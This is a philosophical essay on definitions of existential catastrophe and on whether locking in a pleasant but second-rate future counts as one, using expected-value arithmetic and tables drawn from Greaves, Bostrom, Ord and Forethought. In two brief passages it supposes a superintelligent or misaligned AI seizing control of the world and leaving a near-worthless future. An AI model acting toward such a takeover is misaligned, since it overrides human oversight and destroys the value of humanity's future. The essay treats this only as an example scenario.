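# Narrow-Target Views of Value and Whether Default Futures Are Existential Catastrophes

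## Existential catastrophe and how futures are scored

An existential catastrophe is an event that ruins humanity's long-term future. Human extinction is the standard example, and most philosophers who write on the subject add others, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. The idea matters in ethics because the future could contain so many lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That would allow for 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of normal length, and settling other star systems could allow for vastly more. If those lives would be good, losing them would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history.

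By the same reasoning, a future in which humanity survives and settles into lasting peace, freedom and plenty would miss nearly everything that mattered if the best futures within reach were thousands or billions of times better. Nearly everyone would call such a future a success, and the people in it might never notice what they had missed. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, MacAskill (2025) grants that a future could be wonderful compared with the present and "still fall radically short of what's possible". Bostrom makes a related point with a story about a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, people could pick a future with a dismal flaw that none of them could see when they chose.

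Whether a pleasant but second-rate future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what that term means and on how one could compare the value of two whole futures.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The simplest approach is to draw the line at extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) begins by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that ends the existence of our descendants. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) tightens the wording to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The definition includes "premature" because physics will eventually end all life, and it refers to life rather than *Homo sapiens* because humanity might evolve into successors whose lives matter just as much.

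Extinction is too narrow a test for existential catastrophe, as an example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord shows. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to stop any rebellion, so nobody can escape. It rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano makes farming fail for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction test, the eruption is the catastrophe, but the takeover had already done the worst of the damage. The future can also be ruined without humanity dying out. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, imagine a superintelligent AI that seizes control, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps some humans alive much as people now conserve giant pandas.

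Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of Earth's intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe occurs if the threat comes true. Bostrom includes futures in which humanity reaches the height of its technological powers in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that humanity realises only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix this afterwards.

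Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but Michael Aird's survey of these terms for Convergence Analysis quotes the gloss that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord sorts such losses by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form.

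Both definitions depend on the word "potential", and a second example from Cotton-Barratt and Ord raises a problem for it. A totalitarian regime again takes over the Earth, but now humanity has a slight chance of escaping one day. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people who worry about existential catastrophe want to prevent. If it is one, and humanity later escapes and recovers, then the loss of potential was never permanent. They think the problem is that potential comes in degrees, while the definition treats it as something humanity either has or lacks.

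Greaves further argues that if "potential" means the value of the best future that remains possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow leaves humanity's potential almost intact. Even extinction might leave it intact, because an absurdly unlikely quantum fluctuation could put every atom back in place. These events change how likely the good futures are. Once "potential" takes account of likelihood, Greaves concludes, it amounts to expected value.

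Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world. In his essays, MacAskill uses the term more strictly, for a near-total loss of value this century.

### Expected value

The expected value of a prospect is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an invented example, before any dictator appears, humanity has an 80% chance of a future worth 100 units and a 20% chance of a future worth nothing. The expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

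Suppose the regime from the second example takes over, life under it is worth nothing, and humanity has a 5% chance of escaping and regaining its old prospects. Expected value falls from 80 to 0.05 × 80 = 4, a loss of 95%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even though humanity might still escape. If the regime later closes off the escape route, that is a second existential catastrophe on this definition, because it removes all the remaining expected value. If humanity escapes instead, expected value rises from 4 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

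Greaves writes the definition out more exactly. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event in question, and *X* the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

E[*V*] − E[*V* given *C*] > α × (E[*V*] − E[*V* given *X*]).

The left side is the expected value that the event destroys, and the bracket on the right is what extinction would destroy. α sets how large a fraction of that loss counts as "large". Greaves suggests 90% but finds 50% reasonable too, and thinks the vagueness fairly reflects a vague concept. The choice of α will matter a good deal for ordinary good futures, where the loss may fall well short of total.

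The sum also depends on whose probabilities are used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord intend objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, and also warns against reading "given *C*" too loosely. For example, a dictatorship might have already made itself permanent, though only its inner circle knows. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the catastrophe happened earlier, at the takeover. So "given *C*" should include only the effects of the event, not the facts it reveals.

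### Putting a number on a future

Judging whether a peaceful and happy world has lost a large fraction of its potential value requires a way to score whole futures. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill propose one in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025). Their running example is "common-sense utopia", a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy, living on Earth or beyond it as they prefer. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Science and technology advance without endangering the world. People settle conflicts by bargaining, and there is no war. Nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little.

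On this scale, extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a very well-informed observer would see only a one in ten thousand chance of a better one.

A comparison with a gamble then sets the score of every other future. For common-sense utopia, the comparison is between a guarantee of it and a gamble that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. The gamble is better if *p* is close to 1, assuming that the best feasible future improves on common-sense utopia, and the guarantee is better if *p* is close to 0. At some value of *p* in between, the two are equally good, and that value is the score of common-sense utopia. In general, *v*(*F*) =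 *p* when a guarantee of the future *F* is exactly as good as the gamble.

Suppose one person judges the two options equally good when the gamble has an 80% chance of success. For that person, common-sense utopia scores 0.8. A second person, who thinks the scale of a civilisation matters enormously, judges them equally good when the chance of success is only one in ten thousand, so the same world scores 0.0001. Moorhouse and MacAskill use these scores to illustrate how much theories of value can differ. Futures worse than extinction score below zero. In the same illustration, the worst feasible future scores −1 on some theories and −10,000 on another.

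The test measures how good a future is by the risks a person would accept for a chance at a better one, so a future's score can differ from how much happiness it contains. Someone might believe that a galactic civilisation would hold a billion times more happy lives than common-sense utopia and still give common-sense utopia a score of 0.8, because they think no number of extra lives would justify more than a one-in-five risk of extinction.

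The method needs some assumptions about prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. They are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good;
- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C;
- continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B;
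- independence: mixing the same third prospect into A and B, in the same proportion, never changes which of them is better.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any ranking that obeys all four conditions can be represented by a numerical value function, so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. As with temperature scales, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Setting extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1 fixes both.

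These axioms exclude some views that sensible people hold. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness "a very substantive assumption", since someone might think that two very different kinds of civilisation are not comparable. Continuity excludes the view that a best feasible future would be better than common-sense utopia but not worth any risk of extinction, however small. But the scale doesn't require consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. Someone can think that a gamble is better, in the sense that one should hope for it, and also that nobody has the right to impose it on everyone else.

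With the scale in place, the main terms are easy to state.

| Term | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | A future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go | 1 |
| Near-best future, or eutopia | A future with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future | 0.9 or more |
| Mostly-great future | A future with at least 50% of that value | 0.5 or more |
| Ordinary future | A future in which humanity survives and life may be good, but which is not near-best | Below 0.9 |
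| Extinction | No humans and no morally valuable successor | 0 |

A future that scores 0.6 is both ordinary and mostly-great. The thresholds are only a convenience, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55. A "default future" is how things would go, given survival, without any special new effort to bring about the best outcomes. The term has no row because it doesn't specify a score. Default futures might be near-best or fall far below that, and much of the philosophical dispute is over which.

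### What a low score means

A future can score near 0 without being joyless or worthless, because the score measures its value relative to a best feasible future. By Bostrom's figures, a billion people living on Earth for a billion years adds up to 10¹⁸ years of human life, while the universe that humanity could reach would support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If every year of good life counts equally, and a best feasible future contains 10³⁴ such years, the Earthbound future scores about 10⁻¹⁶. It would still contain more than a million times as many people as are alive today, and all of them could live happy lives.

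Moorhouse (2026), in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, concedes that scoring a future as a tiny fraction can suggest a barren or hollow world, but says this impression is mistaken. The joy and freedom in a future with a score near zero would be "entirely real", and could far exceed all the good that humanity has enjoyed so far. An unrecoverable dystopia with no value and a common-sense utopia that scores 0.0001 both round to 0.00 at two decimal places, even though life would be terrible in the dystopia and better in the utopia than almost anyone's life today.

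Anyone who scores a future below 0.5 has to agree that a 60% chance of a best feasible future, with a 40% chance of extinction, is better than getting the scored future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is hard to accept when the scored future seems wonderful. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of reaching it, with a 99.9% risk of extinction, would be worth giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would probably agree. But refusing that gamble only shows that common-sense utopia scores more than 0.001. To call it mostly-great, one would have to refuse any such gamble with a chance of success below one half.

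## When an ordinary future counts as an existential catastrophe

An ordinary future can have low value without being an existential catastrophe. On the expected-value definition, a catastrophe is a loss, and its size depends on what humanity had beforehand as well as on what remains. If someone thinks that common-sense utopia is worth a hundredth of a best feasible future, that tells us only how much they think would remain. To judge whether it is a catastrophe, they also need a view on how likely humanity was to get something better.

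### A model with three outcomes

Near the end of her paper on definitions, Greaves sketches a model that fits the problem well. Let S be some good condition that the future may or may not meet, and let X be human extinction. She leaves S open, so it can stand for humanity reaching a near-best future. The model assumes that the future has a much higher expected value with S than without it, and a much higher expected value without S than after extinction:

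E(S) ≫ E(not S) ≫ E(X).

Suppose the probability of S is not very close to 0 or 1. The expected value of the future then lies between E(S) and E(not S), some way from both. An event that secures S is an existential eucatastrophe because it raises expected value by an appreciable fraction, and an event that rules S out is an existential catastrophe because it lowers expected value by an appreciable fraction. Making S more likely therefore both reduces existential risk and raises the chance of a eucatastrophe.

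The middle outcome, in which humanity survives, is by assumption far better than extinction. Ending up there can still be a catastrophe, because the drop from S to the middle is much larger than the drop from the middle to X.

The verdict changes when the probability of S is extreme. If humanity is almost certain to get S, then S is "close to being simply the status quo", as Greaves puts it, so losing it would be a catastrophe but securing it would change little. If humanity is almost certain to miss S, securing it would be a eucatastrophe and missing it would not be a catastrophe. Greaves discusses this second case in only one sentence, but it is important here because many people who think the best futures are far better than ordinary ones also think humanity will probably miss them.

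### How much lock-in destroys

Greaves leaves the model in words. The calculation from here on is not hers, though it uses only her definition and some school algebra.

Assume for now that humanity survives and that only two futures are open to it. One is near-best, with a value of 1 and a probability of *p*. The other is ordinary, with a value of *m* somewhere between 0 and 1, and has the remaining probability, 1 − *p*. The expected value of the future is

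*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*.

Now humanity locks in the ordinary future. "Lock-in" means entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and for simplicity the chance of leaving can be zero. The future is now worth *m*, so expected value has fallen by

*p* + (1 − *p*)*m* − *m* = *p*(1 − *m*).

That is the chance of a near-best future multiplied by how much better it would have been. As a fraction of what humanity had before, the loss is

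*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*].

Extinction is worth 0, so immediate extinction would destroy the whole of the bottom line. The fraction is therefore exactly the one to compare with α, the threshold for a "large" loss. If α is one half, lock-in is an existential catastrophe when it destroys more than it leaves behind, which means when *p*(1 − *m*) is greater than *m*. Dividing both sides by 1 − *m* gives the test:

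*p* > *m* / (1 − *m*).

For any other threshold, the loss has to be more than α/(1 − α) times what remains, so the test becomes

*p* > [α / (1 − α)] × [*m* / (1 − *m*)].

At a threshold of 90%, the first bracket equals 9, so the chance of a near-best future must be nine times as high as before.

Four pairs of numbers give very different results:

| Chance of a near-best future (*p*) | Value of the ordinary future (*m*) | Expected value before lock-in | Share that lock-in destroys | Catastrophe at the 50% threshold? |
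|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 91% | Yes |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 9% | No |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 31% | No |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 2% | No |

If humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future, and an ordinary future is worth 0.01, locking in the ordinary future loses just over 90% of expected value, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even at the 90% threshold. If the chance is one in a thousand, the loss falls to 9%. The ordinary future is the same in both cases, but in the second humanity was almost certain to end up there anyway, so making it permanent loses little expected value.

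The third row is perhaps the hardest to guess. Locking in an ordinary future worth a tenth of the best destroys less than a third of expected value, even though it gives up a one in twenty chance of something ten times better. That chance would have to be above 11% for lock-in to destroy half. In the last row, no chance would be high enough for that, because even if humanity had been certain of a near-best future, it would lose only a fifth of what it had by falling to 0.8. In general, locking in an ordinary future can be an existential catastrophe only if *m* is below 1 − α, which is 0.5 for the lower threshold and 0.1 for the higher one.

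### Why a narrow target is not enough

The usual case for treating ordinary futures as catastrophes begins with the claim that the target is narrow, meaning that mostly-great futures are very unlikely, say under 1%, unless people deliberately aim at what is best. This claim alone does not show that a default future would be an existential catastrophe.

The first two rows of the table show why that doesn't follow. If the target is narrow and nobody will aim at it, *p* is tiny, so lock-in can remove very little chance of reaching the best futures. The argument needs both a narrow target and a real chance of hitting it, and it is awkward to believe both.

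They are consistent, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares reaching a great future with powered flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, *p* includes the chance that people will work out what is best and pursue it, so *p* could be substantial however small the target is. How high *p* is depends on whether society would aim for the target, just as *m* depends on which theory of value is correct.

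What counts as a "real chance" also depends on *m*. One in a thousand was far too low when the ordinary future was worth 0.01, but it is more than enough if the ordinary future is worth only a millionth, because lock-in then destroys 99.9% of expected value. The model needs numbers here because a probability very close to 0 can still account for nearly all the value at stake.

When *m* is small, the test at the 50% threshold is almost the same as *p* > *m*. The gamble between a near-best future and extinction is also better than a guaranteed ordinary future exactly when *p* > *m*. So anyone who thinks the guarantee is at least as good as the gamble has to deny that locking in the ordinary future would be an existential catastrophe at this threshold.

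An example from Moorhouse and MacAskill counts somewhat against the view that losing a very small chance of a near-best future is enough for an existential catastrophe. They compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. If value grows in proportion to the resources that a civilisation uses well, the gamble is vastly better, which they grant can seem fanatical. On such a theory, giving up the gamble for a permanent common-sense utopia would be an existential catastrophe. Most people would call it a good trade, and if they are right, common-sense utopia scores at least 0.00001 and the loss is less than half.

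The test also works for real prospects, which contain many more than two futures. Let *E* be the expected value across all of them before lock-in. Lock-in leaves *m*, so the share lost is 1 − *m*/*E*. It is more than half when *E* is more than twice *m*, and more than 90% when *E* is more than ten times *m*. MacAskill thinks that a surviving humanity should expect less than 10% of the value of a best feasible future. If the figure were exactly 10%, locking in a future would be an existential catastrophe if that future scored below 0.05, or below 0.01 at the stricter threshold. Locking in a future that scored 0.06 would not qualify, even though that future would be a great disappointment on this scale.

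### Adding the risk of extinction

We have assumed so far that humanity is certain to survive. Let *x* be the chance that it instead goes extinct. If lock-in doesn't change *x*, including extinction risk makes no difference, because it multiplies the expected value before and after lock-in by the same factor, 1 − *x*.

But lock-in might also remove the danger. A permanent world order could be dull, or unjust in ways that nobody notices, and also very good at preventing wars and engineered plagues. In that case lock-in gives humanity *m* for certain, and the share lost is

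1 − *m* / [(1 − *x*)(*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)].

*The case for trying to make good futures better*, an essay by a researcher at Forethought, uses a toy model with a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a near-best future given survival. Other surviving futures are worth 1% as much as a near-best one. Expected value starts at 0.098. Locking in an ordinary future and ending the extinction risk would reduce it to 0.01, a loss of about 90%, which is almost the same as before. With the one-in-a-thousand chance of a near-best future, expected value starts at 0.0099, so the same lock-in would raise it slightly. If the chance is 10% but an ordinary future is worth 0.8, the lock-in raises expected value by about 8%.

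Like a risk of extinction, a chance of futures worse than extinction reduces the share of expected value lost by locking in the ordinary future, and the same probability can have a much larger effect. In the earlier case with *p* = 0.1, *m* = 0.01 and no risk of extinction, expected value is 0.109. If 9 of the ordinary future's 90 percentage points go instead to a horrific future worth −1, expected value falls to about 0.018. Locking in the ordinary future then destroys 45% of expected value, which is below the 50% threshold for an existential catastrophe, because the lock-in rules out the horrific future as well as the best ones. Somebody who is pessimistic about the alternatives therefore has less reason to regard an ordinary lock-in as a disaster, even if they agree with others about how much better the best futures would be.

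### Events and non-events

A lock-in is an event that one could in principle date. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists some candidates, including the founding of a permanent world government, a decision about the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources beyond Earth.

Humanity could also end up in an ordinary future without losing the best futures at any particular time. Perhaps nobody ever decides against them, but each generation lives well and leaves the larger questions alone until it is too late to act on them. It is odd to call this a catastrophe, because no single event was catastrophic.

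Greaves illustrates the distinction with space settlement. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, whereas never founding one is "a non-event in the literal sense". So one might regard settling space as an existential eucatastrophe without regarding the failure to do so as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a similar case, a planet where life could have arisen but didn't. They find it much clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

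Greaves's paper presents this as a natural way to talk, not a requirement. If any proposition about the future may count as an event, then "humanity never reaches a near-best future" is one, and the earlier arithmetic applies unchanged. With *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.01, its truth would reduce expected value by 91%, whether or not anyone ever locked anything in.

Requiring an existential catastrophe to be a proper event creates a problem when prospects decline in steps. Suppose again that *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.01, and that a series of poor decisions halves the chance of a near-best future four times. The first halving destroys 45% of expected value, and the later ones destroy 42%, 36% and 28% of what is left each time. None of them passes the 50% threshold, but together they destroy 85% of the original expected value. Whether humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe then depends on whether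 the halvings count as four events or one long one, which the definition doesn't settle.

A related puzzle is when to measure the loss. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that made itself permanent in 2010, as everyone has known ever since. By 2023, people's estimates of the future already take the dictatorship into account, so relative to their evidence then, it causes no further loss. It would be absurd to conclude that it was never a catastrophe, so she suggests judging the event by the evidence from before it happened.

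The same remedy applies to an ordinary future that looks nearly inevitable. Suppose the chance of a near-best future is now one in a thousand and the ordinary future is worth 0.01. Lock-in today would destroy only 9% of expected value. But if some earlier event cut the chance from one in ten to one in a thousand, that event destroyed about 90% of expected value and was the existential catastrophe. If the chance was never any higher, no catastrophe has taken place, because humanity never had good prospects of reaching the best futures.

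The expected-value definition measures how bad an event is, which is what matters to someone deciding whether to prevent it. It doesn't measure how bad a civilisation's situation is, and to some people this will seem to miss the point. A civilisation with hopeless prospects is hardly better off for having nothing to lose, and the gap between the ordinary future and the best one is just as wide when the best was always unlikely.

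### Existential eucatastrophe

If the situation is bad and there is little left to lose, the important question is how much there is to gain. Greaves defines an existential eucatastrophe as an event that raises the expected value of humanity's future by an amount comparable to or greater than its expected value before the event, so that the total at least roughly doubles.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the Earth has probably had at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life. The emergence of multicellular life and of intelligence may be others, to the extent that neither was inevitable. They connect the idea with the economist Robin Hanson's "great filter", a barrier that few worlds get past on the way to an advanced civilisation. Before a world passes the barrier, its chance of doing so is small, so the expected value of its future is small too. That expected value jumps once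 the world has passed. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a past candidate, and space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future ones.

Securing a near-best future would raise expected value to 1, multiplying it by about 9, 91, 7 and 1.2 in the table's four rows. The multiple is largest in the second row, where locking in the ordinary future destroys only 9% of expected value. When humanity is likely to miss the target anyway, preventing lock-in preserves little value, but finding a way to reach the target would add a great deal.

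A eucatastrophe need not make a near-best future likely. Suppose a discovery or reform raises the chance of a near-best future from one in a thousand to one in twenty, with the ordinary future still worth 0.01. Expected value rises more than fivefold, from 0.011 to nearly 0.06. The ordinary future is still 95% likely, but locking it in would now destroy 83% of expected value, up from 9% before the change, so the improvement in humanity's prospects has made the ordinary future an existential catastrophe.

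It is less clear how much use people can make of this. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that some people are already working towards eucatastrophes by preparing the world for whatever obstacles come. Greaves finds the connection obscure, since preparing for further dangers is mostly a way of avoiding catastrophes. She leaves open whether there are any plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

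### Measuring against the best that was possible

The need for a real chance comes from using expected value as the benchmark. Bostrom's definition instead compares humanity's situation with the most optimistic potential it could have reached, so, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord notice, "failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe". That benchmark would appeal to someone who wants to call any second-rate future a catastrophe, however unlikely the alternative was.

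"Potential" is hard to define precisely. The simplest definition, the best future still possible, fails in a case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", in which a dictatorship has a 1% chance of being overthrown. Potential in this sense is unchanged, but expected value falls by 99% if life under the regime is worth nothing and overthrow would restore the old prospects.

This benchmark also goes wrong in the other direction for ordinary futures. Suppose the chance of a near-best future is one in a thousand, and then someone eliminates it. The value of the best future still possible drops from 1 to 0.01, a loss of 99%. If they had left a chance of one in a million, the loss would have been zero. A judgment this important should not depend on the difference between one in a million and none. Since hardly any real institution is impossible to escape, almost no lock-in would in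 practice count as a catastrophe under this benchmark, whether the future was ordinary or terrible.

Ord raises another reading in an endnote to *The Precipice*, on which humanity's potential is the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible course. This reading fits the idea that people who drift into an ordinary future have squandered something. They might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a near-best future on their current course, and an even chance if they did everything right. The best course would then have an expected value of about 0.5, so locking in a future worth 0.01 would lose 98% of humanity's potential.

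Greaves also rejects this reading, because it assumes that humanity will act for the best. People worry about permanent dictatorships because they do not expect this, so the reading leaves such scenarios out. The objection seems right for a general definition of existential catastrophe. The reading still has some appeal as a measure of how much humanity wasted, but it does not measure what humanity stood to lose, because it replaces humanity's actual chance of success with the chance that a much wiser species would have.

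Another approach, which Greaves considers reasonable, ignores probabilities and defines an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. Lock-in of an ordinary future worth 0.01 is then a catastrophe if humanity would otherwise have reached a near-best future, but loses no value if humanity would have ended up in the ordinary one anyway. With *p* = 0.1, there is a 90% chance that lock-in lost nothing, and nobody will ever find out whether any value was lost. The approach also has odd results. If helping a stranger across the road affected which people were later born, and one of them founded a permanent dictatorship a century later, helping the stranger would have been an existential catastrophe.

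### Flawed realisation

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Flawed realisation seems to fit a disappointing future, because humanity reaches technological maturity but the result is dismal and beyond repair. A technologically mature civilisation has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches that point.

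One of Bostrom's examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that has no conscious experience. His test is the share of possible value realised, so common-sense utopia could also meet the description, even though nobody would call life there dismal in ordinary English. If it reaches technological maturity and cannot feasibly be improved, it meets the description at a value of 0.01 but not at 0.8. Bostrom accepts that putting a future in this class takes a value judgement.

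If a better future was feasible, its probability doesn't affect whether a locked-in future counts as a flawed realisation. A locked-in future worth 0.01 counts whether the chance of a near-best future was one in ten or one in a thousand. This is the most important difference from the expected-value definition.

The other difference is that the flaw has to be permanent. Greaves uses a deliberately unrealistic example to show that a definition based on expected value alone does not require this. In the 21st century, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people and tortures them all. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value would be as large as the loss from extinction, even though humanity's later prospects would be unaffected. She thinks it may be worth requiring permanence to keep attention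 on realistic cases. The requirement makes sense for an ordinary future in any case, because a civilisation that is worth 0.01 so far but can still change course has not lost the remaining value.

### Near-zero value

MacAskill uses a stricter standard, under which an existential catastrophe is a failure to avoid a near-zero-value future this century. His essays divide the value of the future into two factors, Surviving, which is the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, and Flourishing, which is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it.

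Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with the economist Philip Trammell, defines a future as having near-zero value if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero (between −0.001 and 0.001). It counts humanity as failing to survive if something happens by 2100 that essentially guarantees such a future. MacAskill and Trammell chose a range because a cut-off at exactly zero would exclude most of what people worry about. A misaligned AI that took over the world would probably produce a future with a tiny amount of value, and very few people would want to call that survival. They think the range captures how people use the term "existential catastrophe".

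A future worth 0.01 is ten times the band's upper limit so, as expected, locking it in counts as surviving and flourishing badly, even when the lock-in destroys 91% of expected value.

Theories of value that score ordinary futures much lower cause trouble. If common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, as it does for someone who thinks the scale of a civilisation matters enormously, it is well inside the band. An event this century that made it permanent would count as a failure to survive, along with extinction and takeover by a worthless AI. If value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would also count as a failure. Moorhouse and MacAskill put its value at one 20-billionth of a best feasible future, because humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies.

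Whether a common-sense utopia counts as an existential catastrophe changes how one describes humanity's problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction this century, a 72% chance that humanity locks in a common-sense utopia worth 0.01% of the best feasible future, and an 8% chance of a near-best future. If the utopia counts as surviving, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and can then expect about 10% of the best feasible value, so the main problem is that it flourishes so little. If the utopia counts as a catastrophe, humanity has an 8% chance of surviving and can then expect nearly 100%, so the main problem is that it probably won't survive. Expected value is about 8% of the best feasible value in both cases.

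MacAskill and Trammell admit in a note that the dividing line can be unintuitive, since AI takeovers and human coups can each fall on either side. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that boundary even more blurred. The band's lower edge is also odd, because a future of astronomical suffering, far worse than extinction, scores well below −0.001 and so counts as surviving with negative flourishing. On the expected-value definition, though, locking in such a future is an existential catastrophe whenever humanity's prospects beforehand were better than extinction.

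The definitions agree about only one of the four futures below. In the three ordinary futures, humanity has reached technological maturity and lock-in is irreversible. The chance of a near-best future just before lock-in is *p*.

| Future | More than half of expected value lost? | Best possible future reduced by more than half? | Flawed realisation? | Near-zero value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape | Yes (99%) | No | Unclear, because recovery is possible | Yes, if a 99% chance is close enough to a guarantee |
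| Common-sense utopia worth 0.01, with *p* = 0.1 | Yes (91%) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common-sense utopia worth 0.0001, with *p* = 0.00001 | No (9%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common-sense utopia worth 0.8, with *p* = 0.1 | No (2%) | No | No | No |

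## How a single flaw could cost a future most of its value

Common-sense utopia sounds excellent, so anyone who gives it a low score has to explain what is wrong with it. The first explanation in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* is that a rich, free and happy society could have a serious moral flaw that its people never notice, and could lose most of the value within its reach as a result.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin by observing that people in nearly every society so far have lived with grave wrongs without recognising them, and that today's world is deeply flawed according to many moral outlooks. They then claim that material abundance would not remove such flaws, and that a single one can spoil an otherwise good future.

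### Wrongs that people did not notice

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid rank by birth. Often even the victims did not see that these arrangements were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs rather than a shortage of resources. If they are right, economic growth alone would not have corrected these wrongs.

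In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams develops the historical point into an "Inductive Worry". The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they still kept slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress but could not see how much more was needed. People today are in much the same position, so they probably have blind spots too. Williams adds that a generation free of serious moral error would probably have been raised by one that was nearly free of it, whereas Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

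A second argument, the "Disjunctive Worry", doesn't depend on history. Williams asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed. Society could still be badly wrong about abortion, prisons, foreign wars, the treatment of animals or something nobody has thought of. Someone who is 95% confident about each of 15 independent questions should be only about 46% confident of being right about all of them (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). On many questions, society can also go wrong in either direction, such as by fighting too many wars or by failing to rescue people from tyrants.

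Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the phrase "moral catastrophe" from Williams but change its meaning. Williams uses it for serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility, with examples involving something like a million victims a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill mean any large loss of value, whoever is to blame. The difference matters because a wrong can be dreadful without greatly reducing a future's value. In a society of a hundred billion flourishing people, a million victims a year would be one person in a hundred thousand. Williams gives a good reason to expect some grave wrong, but the claim that it would remove most of a future's value needs further support.

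The survey of present-day outlooks is meant to show that large losses of value are common. According to most religious views, most people follow the wrong faith or none. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the destruction of species and ecosystems, and socialists to extreme inequality. If any of these views is right, the world has lost a significant part of the value it could have had.

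This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the list leaves out people who think the world is doing fairly well, and a "significant" loss need not be most of the value. Factory farming is a better example of how a single flaw could cancel most of the value of everything else. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery, and most of the people who eat them see little wrong with it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

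### What abundance would leave in place

The world's deep flaws today won't necessarily last. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves give the example of a person with chronic pain whose life is otherwise going well. That person's life is far from ideal now, but a cure would put a nearly ideal life within reach. Abundance might likewise solve many of humanity's problems. For example, cheap meat grown without animals could end factory farming even if nobody's moral views about animals changed.

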